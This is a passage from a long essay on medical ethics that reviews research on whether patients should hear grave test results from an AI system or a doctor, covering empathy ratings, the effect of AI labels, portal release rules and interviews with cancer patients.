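Some bad news also comes from tests that nobody was worried about. A scan for a kidney stone may show a tumour in the pancreas, so hospitals would have to ask patients to choose before almost every test. Ploug and Holm cite studies suggesting that people who give consent routinely stop thinking about it, and a patient might tick "AI" on a form just as automatically. She should at least be able to switch to a doctor later, even after the result is in. As long as the request comes from her, the hospital can agree without revealing the result.

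### A machine tonight or a doctor in three weeks

Suppose the clinic asks at the right time, but offers a choice between an AI tonight and a doctor in three weeks. Nearly everyone will choose the AI, and the clinic can then say that its patients prefer it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Waiting three weeks without an answer is hardly a reasonable alternative.

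Supporters of the choice view can reply that taking the AI away would leave these patients with nothing but the wait. A man who takes the bus because he can't afford a car still has good reason to want the bus. This justifies offering the AI, but it doesn't show that the hospital has done enough, and the hospital can't answer complaints about the wait by pointing out that patients chose the AI. The hospital could learn more by asking patients what they would choose if a doctor were also available tonight. If most would choose the doctor, their use of the AI reflects a shortage of doctors rather than a preference for AI.

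How much a hospital must do about the shortage is harder to settle. Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's demand to keep AI out of her care from a demand for a separate service without it. They find the second harder to justify, because a separate service takes staff and money that other patients need. In disclosure, a patient who refuses AI makes both demands, because a doctor then has to spend time telling her instead.

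### Choices that add up

People's free choices can also remove an option for others. Suppose most patients at a clinic choose the AI, so its managers cut the hours that doctors set aside for giving results. The wait for a doctor grows from two days to a week, which leads more patients to choose the AI, and the managers cut the hours again. Eventually a patient who wants a doctor can't have one, although nobody decided to remove that option. A respondent to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* raised a similar worry, asking whether patients could still refuse AI once humans had lost the skill of reporting scans.

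People's preferences may change as they use AI. In a further study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had 981 people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose to discuss personal issues with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. It fell by about ten percentage points among people assigned personal topics and hardly fell among those assigned impersonal ones.

No group in that study spent the month talking to a person instead, but the five-minute experiments did include that comparison. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues see a risk that people will drift towards AI, but judging by each group's first choice, most of this gap seems to have come from people moving away from it. The share choosing AI rose only from about 68% to 70% after a conversation with AI, but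 fell from about 62% to 46% after one with a stranger, perhaps because the strangers were less judgemental than people had feared. A hospital that wants patients to keep a real choice might therefore do well to let them try both.

People can lose an option without being wronged, as the last customer of a shop does when it closes for lack of trade. But if patients have a claim to choose, as this view implies, future patients have it too. The hospital would need to keep some doctors available to give bad news, and keep them in practice, even if today's patients would rather it spent the money on something else.

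### What the patient has not asked for

Suppose a widower chooses to get his scan results from an AI because he doesn't want to be a nuisance, and the scan shows lung cancer. His doctor of ten years might feel that she ought to call him anyway. Tasioulas (2022) gives this feeling some support in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*. He opposes an ethics of AI that aims only to satisfy people's preferences, arguing that ethics is also about living well and what people owe one another.

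But if the doctor rings, she overrides the only preference he has given the hospital about how to hear the news. Supporters of the choice view can say that she owes him an offer of company. People should offer to sit with a grieving friend even if he hasn't asked, but they shouldn't stay once he has said no. The doctor could let the machine tell him and have it add that she has seen the scan and would like to visit tomorrow, if he wants. That would offer company to patients who ticked the box out of modesty without forcing it on those who meant it.

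The patient's choice also has limits. He can excuse the doctor from breaking the news, but that doesn't excuse the hospital from checking the scan or from providing someone who can defend a decision not to treat him.

Other patients never choose. Some leave the form blank, some arrive unconscious, and some would find it cruel to be asked how they want to learn that they are dying. The hospital still needs a default for them. Supporters of the personal-act view would send a doctor, and supporters of the performance view would send whichever messenger did more good overall. The choice view gives the hospital no reason to prefer either default.

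## Whether the same words are worth less from a machine

A hospital choosing a default for these patients would want to know whether kind words do less good when a machine writes them. The answer also matters to the dispute between the performance view and the personal-act view. If people benefit as much from a message when they know AI wrote it, it is harder to believe that a human author adds anything. If they benefit less, the personal-act view can explain why, though the loss also fits the performance view as one more effect. Researchers can test this by keeping the words the same and changing only what readers believe about the author. The resulting change in ratings is the *label effect*.

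### How good the words are

When people aren't told whether a person or an AI wrote something, they usually prefer the AI's wording. In the best-known study, from 2023, Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had answered on a public Reddit forum. Clinicians compared the replies without knowing who had written which, and preferred ChatGPT's 78.6% of the time. They judged 45.1% of its replies empathetic, against 4.6% of the doctors'. ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long.

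Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed that study and nine others. They could pool empathy ratings from four of the ten, and in those AI scored 1.02 standard deviations higher than doctors (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average AI reply scored higher than about 85% of the doctors' replies. But none of the ten studies was a randomised trial, and they mostly dealt with single written answers. In one, about inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT and the specialists scored almost the same for empathy (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), but evaluators found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors in extracts from consultations with several turns. This matters for disclosure because a doctor following SPIKES has to notice how the patient takes each piece of news before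 giving the next.

Busy doctors answering strangers may also be easy to beat. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared AI with stronger human writers. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a human and one by GPT-4. The human replies in the first experiment came from the most compassionate writers in a small online group. Raters who didn't know the source gave these replies 3.50 out of 5 for compassion and AI's replies 4.08. Trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line did no better in a later experiment, scoring 3.47 to AI's 4.08, though they normally help callers by telephone, so writing may not show them at their best. AI's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

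One explanation is that language models learn from vast numbers of people comforting each other. In *Reframing the performance and ethics of “empathic” AI*, Thornton (2026) compares this to the wisdom of crowds. If hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, their errors tend to cancel out, and the average is better than most of the guesses. Similarly, a model's reply may lack the clumsy touches that any one person would add.

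AI empathy may also lack variety. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* describes a sequence of moves, such as paraphrasing the problem and validating the feeling, that fits between 83% and 90% of the AI replies in its main sample. Human replies varied more. A reader may find one AI reply thoughtful but recognise the formula after several, which ratings of single replies would miss.

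### Changing only the label

When Ovsyannikova and colleagues told raters who had written each reply, AI's lead over the crisis volunteers fell from 0.83 points to 0.38. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, measured the effects of wording and label separately. They reused 65 of the questions from the 2023 study, and told 1,454 people, truthfully or not, that a doctor or a chatbot had written the reply. Each participant imagined being the patient and rated one reply. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

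| | Told that a doctor wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply by ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Reply by a doctor | 2.58 | 2.33 |

People rated replies about one point higher when ChatGPT rather than a doctor had written them, and about 0.3 points higher when the label said doctor rather than chatbot. Replies written by ChatGPT but labelled as a doctor's were rated highest. Ruben and colleagues warn that doctors who answer strangers anonymously may write quite differently to their own patients, so the effect of wording could be smaller in a clinic. This doubt applies less to the effect of the label, because it appeared whichever reply people read.

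Those participants were imagining somebody else's illness. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people about their own lives, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply. Some believed another participant had written it during the wait, and the rest believed an AI had generated it. In fact, AI wrote every reply. Across the studies, people who thought a human had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions.

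Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reports that the effect on empathy in that first study was a modest 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who believed the author was human would have given the higher rating about 60% of the time. The effect on a measure of mutual warmth, energy and trust was 0.43. Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford, repeated the study with 272 people and a newer model and found an effect of 0.47 on empathy, so improvements in AI don't seem to have removed the label effect.

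The effect depends on the kind of reply. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes an experiment in which Rubin and colleagues had AI write replies that showed an understanding of what the participant felt, claimed to share the feeling, or expressed concern and a wish to help. Participants rated the understanding replies almost the same whether they were labeled as written by a person or by AI. They rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they believed a person had written them.

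This makes sense if readers are judging whether the words could be true. A sentence that claims a feeling, like the SPIKES line about hoping for a better result, is true only if somebody has that feeling, and the AI label suggests that nobody does. So the two groups had different reasons to believe the same sentence. A hospital that cuts such sentences to be honest might therefore also avoid most of the label effect, though patients might like the shorter message less.

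Other researchers have found a weaker effect. In the first of two experiments by Festor and colleagues, people rated relationship advice labelled as written by a person or by AI, and the label made no clear difference. However, 288 of the 931 participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. Festor and colleagues excluded them, but suspected that the label was too easy to overlook. In the second experiment, they repeated it on every page with an icon of a person or a robot. This time, people rated advice with the AI label 0.31 points lower for quality on a five-point scale, and 0.33 points lower on whether the author seemed to have had similar emotions or experiences. But they still rated advice that AI had actually written higher for quality than advice written by people.

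### Choosing with honest labels

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which replies people read. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose the source and told them the truth about it. In the first of their four studies, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as going to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a deck marked "human" or "AI" and read a reply from it. Research assistants had written the human replies, and ChatGPT had written the AI ones.

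Participants picked the human deck 57.1% of the time. Yet they rated AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale that combined judgements of the reply with how comforted and cared for it made them feel. A second study had much the same result, with 196 students choosing humans 57.8% of the time.

The third study used better human replies, some of them by trained crisis responders. Its 195 students chose humans 62.1% of the time, and AI's lead in the ratings shrank to about 0.2 points. Much of AI's earlier lead therefore seems to have come from being compared with average human writing.

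In the fourth study, 148 people each described six of their own experiences, good and bad, for which they would have appreciated an empathetic response. For each one, they said whether they wanted a reply from a human or an AI, knowing that they would later get real replies to some of them. They chose a human 58.4% of the time. Strangers and ChatGPT then wrote the replies. The 119 people who rated a reply from each source gave the AI's replies scores 0.26 points higher, both for empathy and for how heard they felt. But they rated each source only on experiences for which they had chosen it. If they wanted a human for the experiences that were hardest to respond to, the comparison was unfair to the humans.

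The pattern that Wenger and colleagues call a paradox is familiar. A father may keep his daughter's clumsy birthday card and throw away a better-drawn one from a shop. The comparison isn't perfect, because Wenger's participants also said AI's replies comforted them more, and few fathers would say that of the shop's card. But AI had no reliable advantage over good human responders in how authentic the replies seemed or how connected participants felt to the responder, and these qualities may be closer to what the father values.

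Rubin and colleagues tested the preference differently, by letting people choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person. According to Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person. It is easier to say you would wait when the reply is about an experience that is already over than when it is about a scan result. According to the Harvard article, people who chose to wait expected a human to understand and care more, while those who chose AI mainly wanted speed or were curious. Some would wait even for a human who would read what they had written but not reply.

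In Shi and colleagues' study, by contrast, most participants chose AI over a stranger. But they were choosing a partner for a live conversation and expected less judgement from AI, whereas Wenger's participants only had to read a reply.

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry, 2026) reviews this research and describes "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI's language more highly, but believing that AI wrote it lowers their ratings, and they often want a human anyway. Michael Inzlicht has written in praise of empathic AI and Anat Perry has argued that AI will never convey the essence of human empathy, so they evidently agree on the findings but not on what the findings mean.

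### Sympathy as a forecast

Perry, who also worked on the studies by Rubin and colleagues, thinks people value empathy partly for what it predicts. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), she proposes that real empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person is. A friend who gives up an evening to listen to someone's troubles will probably help next time too. Ong similarly says in *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, that empathy builds relationships people can turn to later.

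A thoughtful message is evidence that the sender cares only if people who don't care are less likely to send one. Suppose half of a woman's colleagues would help her if she fell ill (all the numbers here are invented). When her father dies, 60% of those colleagues write her a long, thoughtful message, and so do 10% of the others. A colleague who writes one is 86% likely to be someone who would help. Now suppose AI makes such messages effortless, so that 50% of the others send one too. A colleague who sends one is now only 55% likely to be someone who would help, slightly above the 50% she would have assumed without the message.

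This could explain why Rubin's participants gave lower ratings to "human" replies when they suspected that AI had helped, although Zhao's smaller study did not clearly find the same. In a conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports experiments in which the effort people believed a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they felt. Wenger and colleagues also found that replies seemed more empathetic when people thought more effort had gone into them, especially when a human had written them. Yet their participants thought AI had made more effort than the humans, perhaps because they were judging how much effort the text would have taken a person.

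If Perry's explanation is complete, it fits easily with the performance view. A patient who hears regret in her doctor's voice may infer that he will return her calls. A hospital could give her the same assurance by having AI name the nurse who will call tomorrow, provided the nurse does call. Researchers could test this by adding such a promise to half the messages and checking whether the label effect shrinks.

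Her explanation seems incomplete. Rubin's participants believed that a stranger had written to them, and they had little reason to expect that stranger's help in future. Perry could answer that the response is a habit, just as people enjoy the sweetness of a diet drink although it no longer signals calories. That answer works less well for the people who would wait for a human to read their story and send nothing back, since silence could teach them nothing about anyone's future behaviour. They seem to have wanted somebody to know what had happened to them, which the doctor on the telephone did and the machine perhaps did not.

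### Belief and fact

No human wrote the "human" replies in Rubin's studies. People felt better because they wrongly believed that someone had felt for them.

Defenders of the performance view take this to show that the benefit doesn't require a person, since believing that a person wrote the reply was enough to produce it. They can add that even the belief is often unnecessary. Ovsyannikova's raters knew which replies came from AI and still found them more compassionate, and Wenger's participants felt more heard by them. On this view, honestly labeling a reply as AI-written does reduce its benefit, but good wording can more than make up for the loss. Inzlicht and colleagues likewise begin by asking how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel.

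The trouble with this reading is that it makes lying attractive. In Ruben's experiment, the highest-scoring replies were written by a chatbot and labeled with a doctor's name. Defenders of the performance view can object that patients would eventually find out and start to suspect every kind message, including those that doctors had written themselves. Rubin's results suggest that suspicion alone makes a message less comforting. This is a good reason for a hospital not to lie as a policy, but a weaker reason not to lie to one patient who will never find out. Most people think that she would have a complaint too.

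Defenders of the personal-act view will compare Rubin's participants to the father whose daughter paid an actor to ring him every Sunday. He was pleased because he believed his daughter was calling, but he wanted her to actually call. Rubin's participants may likewise have wanted a person to feel for them, and been pleased because they thought someone had.

More experiments of this kind won't settle the disagreement. The label effect is good evidence that people care who is behind the words. But participants can rate only what they think they received, so their ratings can't show whether they lose anything when they are wrong about the source, which depends on what makes a life go well.

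But the experiments give some reason to doubt the personal-act view. In Ruben's study, the wording made about three times as much difference as the label, so a patient may get less comfort from a sincere but curt doctor than from a well-written message she knows came from AI. Defenders of the view can say that personal value isn't a kind of comfort, and that the doctor gave her something worth having even if it didn't console her. But they then have to explain why a frightened patient should accept less comfort to get it.

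### What a preference can show

The 58% preference for humans among Wenger's participants doesn't show that delegating sympathy is wrong. In the fourth study, 48% chose a human for most of their experiences, 26% chose AI for most, and 26% split evenly. This is a reason to offer people a human, but it doesn't follow that those who get an AI are wronged. A larger majority wouldn't change this, since nearly every airline passenger would prefer first class and the airline doesn't wrong those it seats in economy.

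A small majority doesn't show that delegating is harmless, either. Defendants who want a lawyer would still have a right to one even if half of all defendants didn't mind going without.

Averages also don't show how much people mind getting a reply from AI. Someone who picked the human deck for 12 of the 20 situations might only slightly prefer humans. Or she might have strongly wanted a human when she imagined her father's death and not cared who answered when she imagined a minor injury. She could also have picked AI a few times out of curiosity, since there was no penalty for trying the other deck.

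These studies offer little evidence about people who are in serious trouble when they read the message. Festor and colleagues point out that they did not measure how much empathy their participants needed, and they suggest that people in medical or palliative care might be more reluctant to accept it from AI.

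## What patients want when the news is grave

Patients' answers seem to conflict when researchers ask how they want to hear bad news. Most people say they want to be told face to face that they have cancer, but most users of patient portals want test results to appear online at once, even if no doctor has looked at them.

These answers came from different people thinking of different news. Some had only imagined having the illness, and others had received results that were abnormal but not grave. The word "abnormal" covers both slightly raised cholesterol and a pancreatic tumour.

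### Imagining the conversation

In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 17 people who met once, for two hours, gave an AI-generated human a rating of 1.68 out of 5. Eleven of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. They discussed a scenario in which a doctor finds from a routine blood test that a patient has diabetes, then leaves an AI figure to tell the patient on a video call. Diabetes is lifelong, but the diagnosis seldom means that death is near. One participant brought up a brain tumour and said, "I don't want AI telling me that".

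The same people gave 3.68 to a chatbot that reads a patient's records and comments on them after laboratory tests, so they were fairly willing to discuss results with AI. Unlike the AI figure, the chatbot had no human face, the patient had to start the conversation, and it didn't take a doctor's place at an appointment. The study can't show which of these differences mattered. Participants also worried about AI's accuracy, and that part of their discomfort should disappear if they believed it performed as well as a doctor.

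A much larger study, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* (Malli, Al-Jifree and colleagues, 2026), did ask about cancer. It surveyed more than 700 people in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, at a hospital and in four shopping malls. Among patients and their relatives, 89% preferred face-to-face disclosure, as did 84% of the public and 99% of clinicians. But the only alternatives were a telephone call, an email and a written report, and the researchers collected the answers between 2019 and 2021, before most people had talked with a chatbot. Someone who rejects an email may mainly want to be able to ask questions, which an AI system could answer. The survey is good evidence that people don't want to learn of a cancer diagnosis from a document, but only indirect evidence about whether they would accept the news from an AI system.

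Some of what these respondents wanted would be harder for a machine to supply. Of the patients and relatives, 78% wanted the messenger to begin with "Allah's will", compared with 28% of the clinicians. Most clinicians preferred to start by introducing the disease. An AI could say the words, but a believer who says them is also sharing a faith with the patient.

Only 36% of the patients and relatives, and 7% of the clinicians, thought that doctors should tell a patient about a poor prognosis. Yet 81% of the patients and relatives wanted patients to take part in end-of-life discussions, which are difficult to hold without mentioning the prognosis. Perhaps people want to talk about dying without hearing a prognosis, or perhaps the wording of the questions affected their answers. Either way, many people in this study would not want a full report to reach the patient automatically, even if a kind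 and clever AI were there to explain it.

Patients and relatives also answered differently from people who had to imagine the illness. Malli and colleagues asked what the messenger should do after breaking the news. Of the 146 patients and relatives who answered, 97 wanted the messenger to stay and explain more. Of 295 members of the public, 104 chose this and 108 wanted the patient left alone for a while. The groups also differed in age and education, which may explain some of the gap, but healthy people may misjudge what they would want if they were ill.

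### A doctor who knows less

In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people in Berlin who were about to have a hip replacement to choose between two options. They could have a doctor who gave lower-quality information, or an AI that gave significantly better information but no contact with a doctor.

The patients answered during real consultations about their operations. The first 12 asked a doctor their questions in the usual way. With the next 12, the doctor typed each question into ChatGPT and read out the answer word for word. The doctor did the same with the last 12, but ChatGPT drew on a document the hospital had prepared.

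All three groups leaned towards the doctor with worse information, but not by much. On a scale where 1 was a slight preference and 2 a moderate one, the groups' averages ranged from about 0.6 to 2.3. (The paper's text and one of its figures label the two options in opposite ways, but its discussion makes clear that patients favoured the doctor.) The preference barely changed during the consultation. It differed between groups, but it had done so before anybody used ChatGPT, and the researchers had not assigned patients at random.

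This question goes further than assuming equal performance, because in it the AI had better information than the doctor. Patients still preferred the doctor, but information is only part of a doctor's performance. Patients may have expected a doctor to notice that they were frightened, or to catch mistakes. Expecting a doctor to catch mistakes would have been reasonable, since 15 of the 39 answers from ordinary ChatGPT contained something false or misleading, as did 5 of the 52 from the version with the hospital's document. The doctors corrected these errors before the consultation ended.

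The same patients strongly agreed that a human doctor is essential to the process, with averages between 5.5 and 6.65 on a seven-point scale. That is hard to reconcile with a slight preference, unless they wanted both a doctor and good information, which the forced choice ruled out. Having both may have helped them, since patients in the doctor-only group asked 20 questions in total, while those in the two ChatGPT groups asked 39 and 52.

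Each group had 12 people, so these findings are tentative. Most hip replacement patients are also looking forward to less pain, and a patient who accepts a machine's answers about how to sleep after the operation might not accept its answer about how long he has to live.

### Results that arrive first

In the United States, many patients now see their test results before anyone has a chance to tell them. Since April 2021, a federal rule under the 21st Century Cures Act has required hospitals to make nearly all test results available to patients electronically as soon as they are ready. Before then, hospitals often held back results that were likely to cause distress, such as HIV tests, genetic tests for Huntington's disease and biopsies suggesting cancer, so that a doctor could speak to the patient first.

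The government now regards such broad delays as "information blocking". The rule has an exception for preventing harm, but it doesn't cover a blanket delay of several days while clinicians check which results might be harmful, according to *FAQ Topics* from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. Patients can still ask to wait. Under federal guidance reproduced by CHCANYS (2022), an association of community health centres in New York, a hospital that delays a result at the patient's request is probably not breaking the rule.

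Most patients who use online portals like getting their test results immediately. Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, surveyed people who had looked at results through the portals of four American academic medical centres, and 8,139 replied. Of those who answered the question, 95.7% wanted to keep getting results immediately, even if no clinician had reviewed them, as did 95.3% of those whose results were not normal.

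These people had experienced what they were asked about, so their answers are more informative than a focus group's. But they were all portal users, and fewer than one in five of those invited replied, so people who dislike getting results online are probably under-represented. Three quarters had received blood tests, and about half scans or biopsies. The "not normal" group also included people who described their result as "other" or didn't know what it was. Steitz and colleagues did not report separately on people who had learned that they had cancer, so the 95.3% figure doesn't show what those patients want.

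Among people whose results were "not normal", 16.5% felt more worried after reading them, compared with 5.0% of those with normal results. Most of the worried still seem to have wanted immediate release. When asked whether they wanted to keep getting results this way, only 116 people in the whole "not normal" group gave any answer other than yes. Even if all 116 were among the 403 who felt more worried, about 70% of the worried said yes.

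It is also unclear how much of the worry came from reading the result on a screen. Steitz and colleagues cite older studies that found a similar pattern of worry when patients heard abnormal results by telephone or in person. To measure what the screen added, researchers would have to compare patients who received the same result in different ways.

*Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* (Hulter, Langendoen and colleagues, 2023) examined the settings that 4,592 portal users at a hospital in the Netherlands had chosen for how soon their results would appear online. After each choice, the portal warned patients that they might see a result before speaking to anyone. For blood and urine tests, 76.9% chose the shortest delay, one day. For scans and pathology, which includes biopsies, 94.8% chose the shortest delay, which the hospital had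 set at seven days so that doctors could talk to patients first.

The larger percentage therefore doesn't mean that patients were in more of a hurry for biopsy results. Nearly a quarter chose to wait more than a day for blood tests, or never to see them, and some of the same people may have been content to wait seven days for biopsy results. Patients also chose these settings in advance for whole classes of tests, and few were probably expecting cancer at the time. Hulter and colleagues interviewed seven of the 43 patients who later changed a setting. Some shortened the delay, in part to have time to take in bad results before seeing the doctor. Others lengthened it because reading results alone had left them disappointed or anxious.

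### Reading first and choosing to read first

Patients often look at a result early, but this isn't always a choice about who should break the news. *Lindenfeld et al. Find Most Patients View Test Results Before the Doctor* (2026), a text posted as Rutgers Bloustein School's, reports on a study by Jemar Bather and colleagues in JAMA Network Open. The study used a 2024 national survey and included 4,982 adults who had taken a medical test in the past year and had online access to their records. Of these, 68.6% had seen results before hearing from a clinician.

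Richwine, Steitz and Everson (2026), in *Patient-Reported Experiences With Viewing and Understanding Test Results in Patient Portals*, analysed the same survey and got 58%, because they also counted patients who had not been offered online access. Only 28% of patients said anyone had let them decide whether to see results before a clinician could discuss them. For many of the others, the result simply appeared. A woman notified that her biopsy report is ready can open it or spend the evening wondering what is in it. Opening it doesn't show that she would have turned down a call from her doctor.

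The two analyses can also give different impressions of how well patients understood what they read. In Bather's, 6.6% of those who looked first understood their results "poorly". In Richwine's, only 66% understood them "well" or "very well". Both figures come from the same question, and the first sounds more reassuring largely because neither includes the 27% who answered "fairly well". In the survey, 89% of patients said that clinicians usually or always explain things clearly during visits. That question was about explanations in general, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that early readers often lack an explanation more than they lack information.

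José Pagán, who worked on the study with Bather, suggested that portals should consider using AI to summarise results in plain language, according to Medical Economics' *Most patients view test results before hearing from a physician* (2026). That would probably just be a convenience for a cholesterol test, but if the portal automatically summarised a biopsy report, the AI would be breaking the news to the patient.

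The surveys in Jeddah and the United States are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear, since the same person could consistently want the doctor in the first and the screen in the second. Malli and colleagues asked how people should hear about cancer without mentioning how long they would wait for the conversation, while Steitz and colleagues asked about waiting without specifying how bad the news was. Neither study asked people to choose between learning of a cancer from a screen immediately and from a doctor days later.

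Other research suggests that preferences shift toward hearing from a person when the news is worse. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a 2026 review, reports that many patients supported immediate access to abnormal results, but some wanted to hear about serious ones from a person before they appeared online. It also describes a study by Schultz and Alderfer in which people caring for children with cancer preferred to hear abnormal results directly from the child's doctor and saw electronic delivery mainly as a supplement. These carers knew what an abnormal result could mean, and they would already have known the doctor.

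### Making everyone wait

Some American states make an exception for the gravest results. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 bars electronic release of certain results until the third day after they are final. It covers scans and pathology reports that are reasonably likely to show cancer, and tests that may reveal a genetic marker. The legislature's stated reason was that learning of a disease like cancer by "impersonal electronic means" can cause stress, anxiety and confusion. Kentucky and California also permit delays, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

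The surveys are weak evidence for or against such laws. Steitz's 95.3% mostly concerns results less serious than those the Texas law covers. Malli's 89% supports a conversation, but a three-day delay leads to one only if a doctor uses the time to call. Otherwise, the patient waits three days and still learns the result from a screen.

Such a law also treats patients who want the result at once the same as those who dread finding it online. Releasing results by default and letting patients ask for a delay, as the federal approach does, fits the choice view better, at least in principle. But it works only if patients know they can ask, and Richwine's 28% suggests that most don't get a clear offer. The federal government proposed a specific exception for patients' preferences but later withdrew it. Reed Smith also sees a potential conflict between the states' delays and the federal rule.

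### Learning the diagnosis from a chatbot

While lawmakers consider how long to hold results back, some patients are already getting grave news from AI. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, interviewed 20 people at a cancer clinic in Antalya, Türkiye. All had been diagnosed within the past six months and had used a chatbot since, most often ChatGPT.

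One participant, a 42-year-old woman with early breast cancer, couldn't understand the medical terms in her biopsy report, so she uploaded it to a chatbot for an explanation. She learned from the chatbot that she had cancer, and then made an appointment with her doctor. Alemdar and colleagues report that some other participants learned their diagnosis this way, but don't say how many.

The hospital released a document, and the patient took it to an AI because no person was available to explain it. Nobody delegated the task to AI in the usual sense. Patients could still hear bad news from AI even if their hospital had a firm policy that only doctors deliver it.

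Participants generally found that any relief from a chatbot was temporary and that lasting reassurance came from the doctor. A woman of 34 had ChatGPT interpret screenshots of her reports while she waited for her appointment. She felt "a preliminary relief", but said that hearing it from her doctor was completely different. Another woman was so alarmed by a chatbot's answer that she didn't go to bed until morning. Her doctor then comforted her, and she has stopped asking chatbots about illness.

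They trusted doctors more because a doctor could examine them, knew their history and could see from their faces when they were hiding something. A doctor also took responsibility for decisions, which is close to what patients are owed according to the answerability view. "Maybe the answers given are the same," said a man with stomach cancer, but the machine has no feelings and tells him directly, whereas his doctor would prepare him first. His objection that the machine has no feelings fits the personal-act view, but preparing a patient is a matter of technique, and a machine that followed SPIKES would do it too.

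These interviews come closer than any of the surveys to the situation of a patient who gets grave news from AI, but they don't show that a human messenger reassures people better than an equally good machine. Patients who asked a chatbot what a test result meant mostly did so before a doctor had explained it, when they knew least. The doctor came later, and could examine them and plan their treatment. Fourteen of the 20 patients had early-stage cancer, so their doctors often had something hopeful to add. Only two had stage IV disease, in which cancer has usually spread to distant parts of the body. A doctor with no treatment to offer would have less reassurance to give, and might have to rely more on being present.

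The interviewer may also have influenced the answers. He was a cancer specialist who treated some of the participants, and patients may hesitate to tell such a doctor that a chatbot did better. Alemdar and colleagues tried to limit this by inviting criticism of doctors and having the transcripts analysed by colleagues who were not treating the patients. Another limitation is that the study included only chatbot users. This excluded seven of the 27 patients considered, who might have been more hostile to AI.

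Some participants hid their chatbot use from their doctors because they feared it would seem disrespectful. One man who did mention it said his doctor threw the paper back at him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. When patients hide what they have learned, doctors have a harder time breaking bad news. Under the SPIKES protocol, a doctor should find out what the patient already understands, but he may not realize that she has known her diagnosis for a week.

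### A lump that was probably harmless

A chatbot can break the news by accident, but a doctor might also use one deliberately to draft a reply to a worried patient. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) tested such replies on 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Each member read up to three imaginary exchanges, about a repeat prescription, a drug's side effects and a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, now a very old model, wrote the others. Some replies carried a note crediting the doctor or AI, not always truthfully, and others had no note.

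On a five-point scale, people were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors'. They were 0.13 points less satisfied when the note said that AI was used than when it said that the doctor had written the message. They also felt 0.43 points more cared for by the AI's wording and 0.19 points less cared for with the AI note. The two effects seemed to be independent. If they add up, a correctly labelled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labelled doctor's reply for satisfaction, and 0.24 points higher for feeling cared for.

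Cavalier and colleagues expected the AI note to matter more when the topic was serious, but they found no clear sign of this. Their finding doesn't show how people react to AI when the news is grave, because even the most serious case in the study, a message about possible cancer, gives the patient good news. In the exchange they wrote, a patient has already seen a scan report describing a lung mass that is probably a hamartoma, and asks whether to worry. Both replies explain that such growths are most commonly benign and offer an appointment.

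The AI note also said that the doctor had checked the message for accuracy before sending it, so participants were judging AI's help with a letter that the doctor still stood behind. In a follow-up survey, 893 of them ranked five ways of disclosing the AI use. The most popular first choice, with 33%, was that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". The only version that used the words "artificial intelligence" was the first choice of 9%. People seem to like being told that the doctor is the author, but that description would be misleading if AI drafted the message and the doctor only checked it.

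### What a trial would need

None of these researchers randomly assigned patients to hear a grave diagnosis from a person or from an AI. Donner's patients had real consultations, but a doctor read out the machine's answers and none of them was dying. Alemdar's patients had cancer, but they chose the chatbot themselves and there was no comparison group. The preference for a human messenger is therefore well supported, but these studies have largely not tested whether patients do better with one.

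A trial would have to be large. If 20% of patients coped badly a month after hearing from a doctor, and 30% did after hearing from an AI (both numbers are invented), researchers would need about 290 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to get consent before anybody knew the results, so if one biopsy in five shows cancer, they would need to enrol about 2,900 people to get the roughly 580 with grave news.

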